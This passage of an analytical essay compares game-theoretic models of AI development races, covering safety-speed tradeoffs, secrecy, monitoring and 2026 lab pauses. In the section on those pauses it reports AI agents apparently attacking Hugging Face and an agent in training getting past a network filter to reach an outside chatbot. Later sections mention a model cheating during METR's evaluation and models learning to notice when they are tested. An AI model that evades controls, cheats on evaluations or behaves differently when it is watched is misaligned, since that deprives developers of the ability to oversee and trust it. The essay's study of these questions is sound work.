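The exponents also determine whether a higher chip price makes a race safer. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, that factor is 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and 0.71 when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that, for identical developers, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ were lower than α/β, a government that taxed chips to make a race safer could make it more dangerous.

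A large enough subsidy for one developer pushes the chance of a disaster toward zero, because that developer can afford to spend heavily on safety and its rivals can barely compete. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, and so may helping the more careful of two developers, since the other may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at a limited number of settings but didn't prove them in general.

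The argument is strongest in its first two steps. For the third, Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety responds to computing power, and they rely on results from some safety benchmarks. They show what happens at different values of θ rather than estimating it, so they still stipulate the slope of the tradeoff, although they partly derive its form.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) start from the same kind of budget and ask what happens when more firms divide it. The firms in their model are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. As the industry splits into more firms, it spends more of the same total on speed and less on safety, which makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical market size, firms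 keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size it also makes AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper computing power depends on how safety and performance respond to it. Someone designing a policy on chips would need to know both that response and the size of the market.

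A fixed budget creates a tradeoff between any two kinds of spending, so the amount of speed a lab gives up for safety matters a great deal. That amount could be small. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a lab that moved its entire 5 percent safety share into capability research would shorten an 18-month takeoff by only about half a month. That figure relies on Gan's assumption that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. The budget also may not be fixed, since a lab can raise more money or take computing power away from customers.

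### Waiting until people understand the technology

A developer can also be unsafe by acting too early. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to reduce its risks, which all the states share. The tradeoff between safety and speed is clear here, because waiting takes time. How much safety a state gains from a given delay depends on how much it would learn during that delay.

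The model shows how safety research can backfire through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because something has become safer. Suppose a state values a strategic advantage at 1, no advantage at 0 and a disaster at −1. It can deploy a modest version of a technology, with a 2 percent risk of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 40 percent chance of gaining the advantage. That is worth about 0.37. A powerful version has a 50 percent risk of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 70 percent chance of gaining the advantage, which is worth −0.15. The state therefore deploys the modest version, with its 2 percent risk of disaster.

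If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15 percent, that version becomes worth about 0.45. The state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 15 percent. The world would end up safer than at the start only if researchers cut the powerful version's risk below 2 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this kind of response can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

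A reader's comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, an EA Forum post, questions whether risk compensation applies to AI. The effect requires developers who are holding back because of the danger, and the commenter doubts that AI developers are holding back. In the example, if the state were already deploying the powerful version, cutting its risk from 50 to 15 percent would be a pure gain.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so helping it catch up would add to the danger. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast,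 a smaller lead always means more danger. The participants studied by Fernández Domingos and Han took more risks after falling behind, which fits the idea of a laggard that gambles, although their game was much simpler.

### Safety knowledge that grows with time

Gan's labs have fixed safety spending and choose only how fast to advance. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also choose how fast to advance as they approach a safety threshold that rises over time. Developers in these models don't neglect safety work, but they reach dangerous capabilities before they have learned enough from it.

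Gan represents learning with a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, that grows by about 0.086 a month. Knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*), so an extra year of learning reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. If every racing lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

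Going slower is not always safer, because it also means more time with dangerous systems. Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system.

A slower takeoff can be riskier when the added time outweighs the added knowledge. Suppose there is no step hazard, and the state hazard begins at 2 percent a month and does not depend on the system's capability. With Gan's rate of learning, an 18-month takeoff would carry a 17 percent risk and a 30-month takeoff a 19 percent risk. The extra year adds exposure, and there is no especially dangerous late stage that the extra knowledge could make safer.

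Delay reduces the risk in Gan's baseline because Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months at full speed. If state hazard made up more than about 79 percent of the total, no contest for the prize, however sensitive, could reproduce the racing speed that Gan imposes.

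Gan fitted the assumed rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a target taken from the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario. It is reasonable to expect developers to learn about a danger as they work on it, but the rate is a forecast rather than a measurement.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

A tradeoff between safety and speed doesn't always lead companies to cut corners. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market sooner, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures, which raises the minimum level of safety a company can get away with. They say there may also be other reasons, for example that trying to build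 a strong lead isn't always the best way to compete.

*To regulate or not* includes a penalty of this kind, because an unsafe developer loses a round's income if it is exposed. This penalty is enough to favour safety in the very long race, but it hardly matters in the short one. Before allowing for disaster, an unsafe developer with a safe rival could earn 151 per round, and even certain exposure would reduce that by only about 1. A drug regulator has much more power over companies because it can deny them the prize by refusing to approve a product.

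Askell and colleagues expect customers, regulators and liability law to put less pressure on companies to make safe products in AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators may struggle to as well. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. Liability is also a poor deterrent to a catastrophe, because a court can't take more from a company than the company has.

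The argument that safety reduces speed holds only if a company can shift resources between safety and other work and has already cut any spending that is less worthwhile than safety. A company with a failing side project, for example, could speed up by ending that project without cutting its safety team.

Safety work may also make a product more valuable. Askell and colleagues note that customers who can tell how safe products are will pay more for safer ones. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be low or even negative for this reason. Their example is driverless cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are both safe and good at driving.

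Some safety measures make a product less useful without making it slower to build. A driverless car that works only on highways is safer than one that also handles city streets, but fewer people will want it. That could reduce sales without delaying the launch. Demand from customers who value safety might make up for the lost sales, but it would not recover the time a developer spent on testing. A modeller who wants the slope of the tradeoff between safety and speed should therefore measure lost time separately from lost revenue.

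### What the pauses of 2026 cost

More direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

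OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved a new model's planned October release, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

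These cases show that safety can slow developers down, at least in the short run, since the companies stopped work they would otherwise have done. They also weaken the objection that AI developers never hold back, which makes risk compensation somewhat more plausible. But they don't show how much the companies' progress slowed. A two-week pause may delay the next model by less than two weeks, because staff and chips can do other work in the meantime, or by more if other teams are waiting for the results. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, but outsiders can't easily tell when the release would have begun without the hold.

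The pauses could be evidence that too little safety work slows a developer down. OpenAI stopped training because its agents had escaped its controls. If an extra week of work on those controls had prevented the escape, it might have saved time overall. The time lost to a pause after a failure is therefore a poor estimate of the time needed to prevent that failure.

*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race models, in which a developer with a large lead can take more precautions. The change is good evidence that Anthropic expects a general pause to set it back. Yet a few months later the company paused some of its riskier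 training, so it evidently found a limited pause acceptable.

Even if the length of the delay were known exactly, its effect would differ between models. Half a month's delay would lower a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 4 percent in Gan's baseline contest. In *To regulate or not*, a developer that had been level with its rival would lose the whole prize. A modeller would also need to know how much the delay improved safety, which none of the durations measures.

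| Model | What sets the slope | Source of the value | Evidence that would help to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To regulate or not* | How many times faster unsafe work goes | Assumed | Completion times for similar projects with more and fewer safety checks |
| Jensen and colleagues | How safety and performance respond to computing power | Power laws supported by benchmarks; exponents varied | Safety and performance results at several sizes of safety budget |
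| Gan | How quickly safety research lowers the hazard | Fitted to a forecast | Rates of serious failure in similar systems after different amounts of safety research |

Developers are in the best position to collect this evidence. After a pause, a company could publish how far its release dates slipped and how often the same kind of failure recurred under the new safeguards. Minor failures would be the easiest to count, but they might be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophes, because developers can't wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure that risk.

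## How knowledge of rivals changes the result

In the 2013 model, a race generally becomes more dangerous as developers learn more about their own capability and each other's. Roussel and colleagues restated this in 2026, calling too much knowledge of a rival's progress an information hazard. Other recent models reach the opposite conclusion, because their developers race when they can't see soon enough what rivals are doing. Luck explains part of the disagreement. The rest comes from differences in what developers observe, which may be how capable a rival is or whether it has slowed down.

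### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rules of the 2013 model for two developers but pick the winner by the logistic formula, with decisiveness *m*, so a developer that is behind can still win by chance.

Luck matters most when two developers are level and know it. Under the 2013 rule, neither would take any precautions, because even the smallest cut in safety turns an even race into certain victory. In the logistic contest, a cut of ε raises a level developer's chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. With enmity at 1, each extra win is worth *s*, so the cut gains *sm*ε/4. It also costs ε in the half of races that the developer would have won anyway. The two balance when *sm*/4 equals 1/2, which means

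*s* = 2/*m*

Each developer then chooses a safety level of 0.2 at *m* = 10 and 0.4 at *m* = 5. At *m* = 2 or below, both take full precautions.

The next table extends the calculation to unevenly matched developers. It shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's payoffs, when information is public and enmity is 1.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Higher score always wins | *m* = 10 | *m* = 5 |
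|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 71% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 43% | 37% |

Luck makes the close race much safer and the lopsided race a little more dangerous, because a laggard that takes few precautions now wins some of the time.

When capabilities are revealed, developers who discover that they are far apart compete less, but those who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead. If a small lead decides the winner, the added danger in close races can outweigh the safety gained in the others. As luck matters more, close races become much less dangerous, and public information becomes safer than private information.

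Making the race slightly less decisive improves safety less when information is private. A developer that can't see its rival has to prepare for every rival it might have, and most of those are too far ahead or behind for a little luck to matter. It therefore has less reason to change its safety level.

The published solutions use a function *F*(*x*), the chance that a developer with capability *x* would beat a randomly drawn rival that is equally safe. With no information, each developer chooses

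*s* = µ/(2*e*[*F*(µ) − *F*(0)])

and with private information, a developer with capability *x* chooses

*s*(*x*) = ∫*F*(*c*)^*e* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*e*

where the integral covers all values of *c* up to *x*. Both formulas have a cap of 1. In the first, *F*(µ) − *F*(0) is how much likelier the best possible developer is to win than the worst. Luck shrinks that difference, so safety rises. If the higher score always wins, *F*(*x*) is simply *x*/µ, and the formulas turn into the ones from 2013. Public information has no simple formula outside special cases such as a tie, so Emery-Xu and colleagues solved it by computer.

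In the main example, µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. At those values, the 2013 formulas give a 20 percent chance of disaster with no information and about 49 percent with either private or public information. In the logistic contest, the riskiest of the three is public information when *m* is above 6 and private information when *m* is below 6.

When *m* is 6, the average capability gap between two developers in this example, 0.48, would already give the leader a 95 percent chance of winning if both were equally safe. So openness is safer here unless the race is very predictable. The switching point would be different at other values of µ and enmity.

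Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, and this part of the 2013 result still holds at every level of decisiveness. This finding is of little practical use, though, because a developer can hardly choose to forget how capable it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as it could if both sides test dangerous systems during the race. This makes the race more dangerous under all three kinds of information. With no information and enmity of 1, for example, developers choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count, because each developer's precautions slow it down just as much but determine only half of the overall safety.

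### What the weapons programmes can support

Emery-Xu and colleagues published the model in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023. It covers any powerful and dangerous military technology, and most of their evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons. To support the premise of private information, they cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which worked in closed cities that most maps left out. To support the premise that the contest depends on the size of the lead, they cite scientists in both programmes who said fear of a rival catching up pushed them to put performance ahead of safety.

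These assumptions are borrowed from the original programmes, where they are sound, but they apply to AI only if AI developers can keep secrets as well as a wartime government could and fear their rivals as much as it did. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AI scientists put a high value on sharing their work, and predict that states may become more secretive as the rewards become clearer.

The argument for including luck is broader because it applies to research in general, including AI. Researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas in new ways, and nobody can be sure which combination will work. This uncertainty is a reason to reject the rule that the higher score always wins, but it doesn't determine the value of *m*. The paper assumes a linear tradeoff between safety and performance without arguing for it, and lists this among its restrictive assumptions.

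Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It raised spending sharply, and later went ahead with the first test even though some of its scientists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when progress is hard to predict, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

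Their other cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues blame that mistake for the American build-up. But by their own figures the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the mistake was corrected. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carelessly a country builds them.

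Two cases fit the theory better. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States how close the race was, and President Eisenhower sped up a programme he had given low priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Cases chosen to illustrate a model can show that its mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates.

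### Stopping when a rival can see it

Developers in these models choose once. What they know about a rival can affect that choice, but they can't respond to what the rival does next. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms respond to each other during the race. Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they continue to earn profits.

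If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology never advances past a fixed threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and that the hazard starts at 10 percent a year and doubles annually. The hazard reaches 50 percent a year after about 2.3 years. From then on, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too, because the hazard outweighs the extra profit.

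A firm whose rival is still advancing can predict how the rival would respond if it stopped. The rival would see that it was now the only one taking the risk, and would stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither goes beyond 2.3 years.

In the example, the chance of disaster before reaching this threshold is 44 percent. If each firm's progress lowers the other's profit at a rate of 25 percent a year, advancing together raises their profits at a rate of only 25 percent a year. So if the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose to stop after about 1.3 years, with a 19 percent chance of disaster. Perfect observation limits the race, but the firms still go further than they would like.

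In practice, a firm may not learn right away that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it moves ahead while the firm that stopped stands still, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with two firms already past the threshold, facing a constant hazard that would bring a disaster after one unit of time on average. In multiples of current profit, racing until disaster is worth 1.18 to each firm, and stopping is worth 10 to each if both stop. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets 0.74.

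If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, and so is both firms stopping. In this example, the average delay must exceed 15 units of time, which is 15 times the average wait for a disaster. The threshold is this high because the reward for mutual stopping is so large that a firm will stop even if its rival has only a small chance of finding out in time.

With faster detection, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, unless a disaster comes first. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it can move ahead before the news arrives. Both may therefore hold out for a while, but the faster the detection, the less each gains by waiting.

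### When faster detection first hurts and then helps

The result assumes each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit a game in which each firm wants to stop if the others do, but they are weak evidence because a firm that would never stop could say the same thing.

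Fudenberg and Koh therefore add the possibility that a rival never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the odds that the rival is willing to stop. If the odds are 0.09, each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop.

The two firms might plan to stop on the same date, but each could instead keep going until it had confirmation that the other had stopped. If the rival is the kind that never stops, waiting for confirmation keeps the firm from stopping for nothing and raises its payoff by 0.44, from 0.74 to 1.18. If the rival has stopped, waiting leaves the firm worse off, because the danger continues until the news arrives.

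With an average detection delay of 4 units, a firm that waits when its rival has already stopped loses 5.88. Multiplying by the odds gives 0.53, which is more than 0.44, so the firm stops as planned. With an average delay of 2 units, the loss is 4.55, and multiplying by the odds gives 0.41, which is less than 0.44, so the firm does better to wait. Its rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops. Faster detection makes the plan fail because it reduces the loss from waiting for proof.

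Even faster detection helps again, because it gives a firm a reason to stop first. If a rival that is also willing to stop will notice almost at once, the first firm will be the only one stopped for just a short time.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Result when trust is 0.09 |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
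| Less than 0.56 units | Two willing firms may still race until disaster, but they don't always do so |

Even with instant detection, the guarantee in the bottom row allows up to a 30 percent chance that two willing firms never stop.

The harmful middle range exists only when trust is very low. With the example's numbers, each firm must give its rival between about a 7 and a 12 percent chance of being willing to stop for faster detection to remove the plan to stop together and leave only racing. These percentages would be higher if mutual stopping were worth less compared with racing. The result is a reason for caution about small improvements in monitoring between bitter rivals, but not a general argument for secrecy.

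The limit on the race also depends on stops being permanent. If a firm could restart, its rival could no longer assume that a stop ended the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could then keep a race going beyond the threshold, or help firms stop well before it. AI companies do restart, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it lifted the hold on its largest training run.

### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

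In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and speed up whenever they like. Safety research and institutions set a threshold that rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, while a firm's capability can rise at any rate from 0 to 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that ends their profits. Until then, each firm earns at the rate

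profit = exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α is greater than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit by more than equal progress by its rival lowers it.

The gap in income between firms widens gradually as the gap in capability grows, with no finish line and no moment at which the loser's income suddenly drops, so the prize is not winner-take-all. With α = 2 and β = 1, two firms that are both at capability 1 earn 2.7 each. If one moves up to 1.1, it earns 3.3 and the other earns 2.5, about 74 percent as much. A firm that fell a full unit behind would earn only 5 percent as much as the leader, so a large enough gap comes close to winner-take-all. Fudenberg and Koh chose this income formula to simplify the analysis, so it is a stipulated assumption.

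Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed, both firms are exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, rising with the threshold, they are safe. If both race, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, which adds (α − β)/2, or 0.5, to its profit growth rate. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms are better off racing, even after counting their own losses from a disaster, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Rivalry isn't the problem in this case, because the firms would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement. People outside the industry would bear risks that neither firm counts.

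The calculation changes for a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. It then loses α/2, or 1, by slowing down, because it gives up its own progress and its rival advances anyway. So if the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm wants to do what the other does, and there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pace. This is a trust dilemma, and both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they pace.

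Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but always racing is not. A leader at the threshold can slow down and gain a period of safety even if its rival keeps racing, because only the leading technology creates danger. When the hazard is high enough, that period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

In general the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, a constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, firms are more patient, or the hazard is higher, so two firms that take the danger seriously may cooperate where two complacent ones would not.

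In the middle region, a small difference in payoff can separate the two equilibria. In one example, the leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, its rival is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the rival will race forever, the leader gets 0.345 from racing immediately and 0.340 from slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. The leader therefore races, for a gain of less than 2 percent. It would slow down if it could count on the rival to start pacing after catching up.

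A leader far above the threshold may keep racing even if its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. The model assumes that the firms' actions don't affect how fast the threshold rises.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Until this point, each firm can see its rival's current capability, so it can tell at once when the rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays inside the firm for a fixed lag before it becomes public and starts to affect profits and danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of 1 − *g* per unit of time. When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but it can't undo the lead.

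The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. The values in the table come from the paper's formula, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 as in the earlier example, plus a discount rate of 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria with no lag | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | Pacing impossible |
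| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing and pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing, so even a small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. At 0.9, the danger offsets a much larger lead. The last row needs a qualification because Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium when there is a lag. Under that definition, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard, even where pacing is one too.

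They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having evaluators, such as METR staff, work inside the company. The argument for this depends on the hazard. Evaluators could make pacing possible in the middle rows but not in the top row, where firms would race even if they could see all of their rivals' progress.

### Observing capability and observing conduct

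The findings conflict less than they seem to, because developers learn different things at different times. In the 2013 model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, developers learn about capability before making a single choice. They can then see how much they could gain by cutting corners, and rivals cannot respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers learn about each other's conduct while there is still time to respond, so a firm has to consider how its rival would react to it speeding up.

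A single source can supply information about both a rival's capability and its conduct. For example, an evaluator might report that a rival's unreleased system is just behind the leader's and that the rival has kept to the agreed pace all year. The first fact could tempt the leader to cut safety, while the second gives it a reason to keep to the agreed pace itself. Repeated reports on capability also reveal conduct, because a system better than the agreed pace allows is evidence that its developer has been racing.

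In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, both players saw the same information throughout, including each other's moves. Players tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, which fits the idea that people respond to what a rival does, but the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if moves had been hidden.

The two kinds of model become equivalent when detection is very slow, because a developer whose rivals discover its conduct only after the race is over is in effect making a single choice. Which kind suits AI therefore depends mainly on whether rivals can notice and respond to a burst of speed before the developer gains a lead that no response can undo.

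If AI could improve itself from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, a model with one choice would fit well, since a rival might not have time to react. If the improvement took several years and involved many new systems, a game played over time would fit better. The companies' pauses in 2026 support the second structure for now, because they show that developers can change course partway through their work.

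The prize also affects whether the threat to start racing works as a deterrent. When profits depend on the current gap between developers, a rival can win back some of what it has lost by racing, so its threat can deter. A developer that had gained a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the threat.

Growth in computing power during a pause could change the result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop advancing capability but continue to install chips. A country that secretly restarts after two years therefore has far more computing power than one that restarts on the first day, and it makes the same progress in less time. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted after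 two years.

As that time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively to deter cheating. In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative because they depend on assumed costs and a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The reasoning behind them starts from a feature of AI, so it is a derived assumption. AI progress depends on computing power, and chips installed during a pause are available to anyone who breaks it. If an agreement also limited new chips, the time would shrink more slowly.

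Decisiveness would still matter in a race with only one choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. AI systems improve predictably with computing power, which is a reason to expect that the best-equipped developer will usually win, and so to worry about revealing that two developers are close. If the last steps to advanced AI depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, luck would matter more and openness would be safer. Records of how often the developer with the most computing power had the best system a year later would help to show which case is more likely.

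How a firm responds to seeing a rival stop also depends on the source of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains for as long as the technology exists. In that case, a firm weighs the profit from advancing against only the risk that advancing would add. If the existing risk is severe but further progress would hardly raise it, seeing a rival stop gives a firm little reason to stop too.

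Letting rivals monitor a developer is different from publishing research, which also gives them some of the developer's capability. As Gan points out, monitoring how much computing power a lab devotes to safety does not make any of its research findings public.

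## How well AI developers can observe each other

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on what developers can see about each other, which most race models assume without justification. Deriving what they can see requires starting from how companies build and sell AI, because this makes some facts about a developer much easier to observe than others. A rival may want to know how good the developer's released models are, how good its unreleased ones are, how much effort it puts into safety, and whether it has slowed down.

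### Released models

An AI company earns money by selling access to its models, and it can't easily stop rivals from buying that access on the day of release and testing the model however they like. Released capability is therefore close to public information. This premise is derived from the need to sell, so it would fail for a developer that kept its best systems off the market.

A single test score can understate what a model can do. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on a personal blog, describes a June 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models solved harder tasks when testers let them produce more text and make more attempts. A rival with a small testing budget could therefore underestimate a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that developers may make the public version of a model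 refuse tasks such as hacking. A rival testing that version might mistake refusal for inability.

### Unreleased models

A developer has a new AI system before its customers do, and until its release rivals mostly have to guess about it. Fudenberg and Koh base the lag in their formal model on this gap between internal and deployed systems, for which they cite a May 2026 report by METR.

Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing its output. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Rivals could read the papers, but they couldn't test the model, count its failed attempts or see how much each result cost.

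OpenAI disclosed more on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) after its initial training on a huge body of text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 percent.

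Pachocki accepts that publishing these scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand." Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier labs typically guard such data as trade secrets. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) says Microsoft AI followed by reporting that its own base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

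Log-perplexity scores don't establish which developer is ahead, even when they come from the same dataset. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason step by step, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. A rival that tracked only this measure would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress. Scores also vary with how a developer splits text into tokens and with its training data, so they are harder to compare between companies than within one.

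Data centres are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so rivals can watch construction and estimate power use long before a model comes out. But rivals can't tell from power use whether the chips are training a new system or serving customers, or how good the training method is. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that new algorithms keep upsetting predictions based on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer whose secret methods are a year ahead needs only one data centre to match a rival's three.

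### A developer's knowledge of itself

Developers may not know how capable their own models are, even though they can test them. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

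People inside OpenAI face a problem similar to that of METR, an outside tester. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would arrive at which log-perplexity. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, which would make test results less reliable evidence of how they behave otherwise.

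In the 2013 model's no-information case, developers don't know even their own capability. This seems less odd given that a developer can still misjudge what it has built, even though the route to advanced AI is clearer now than it was in 2013.

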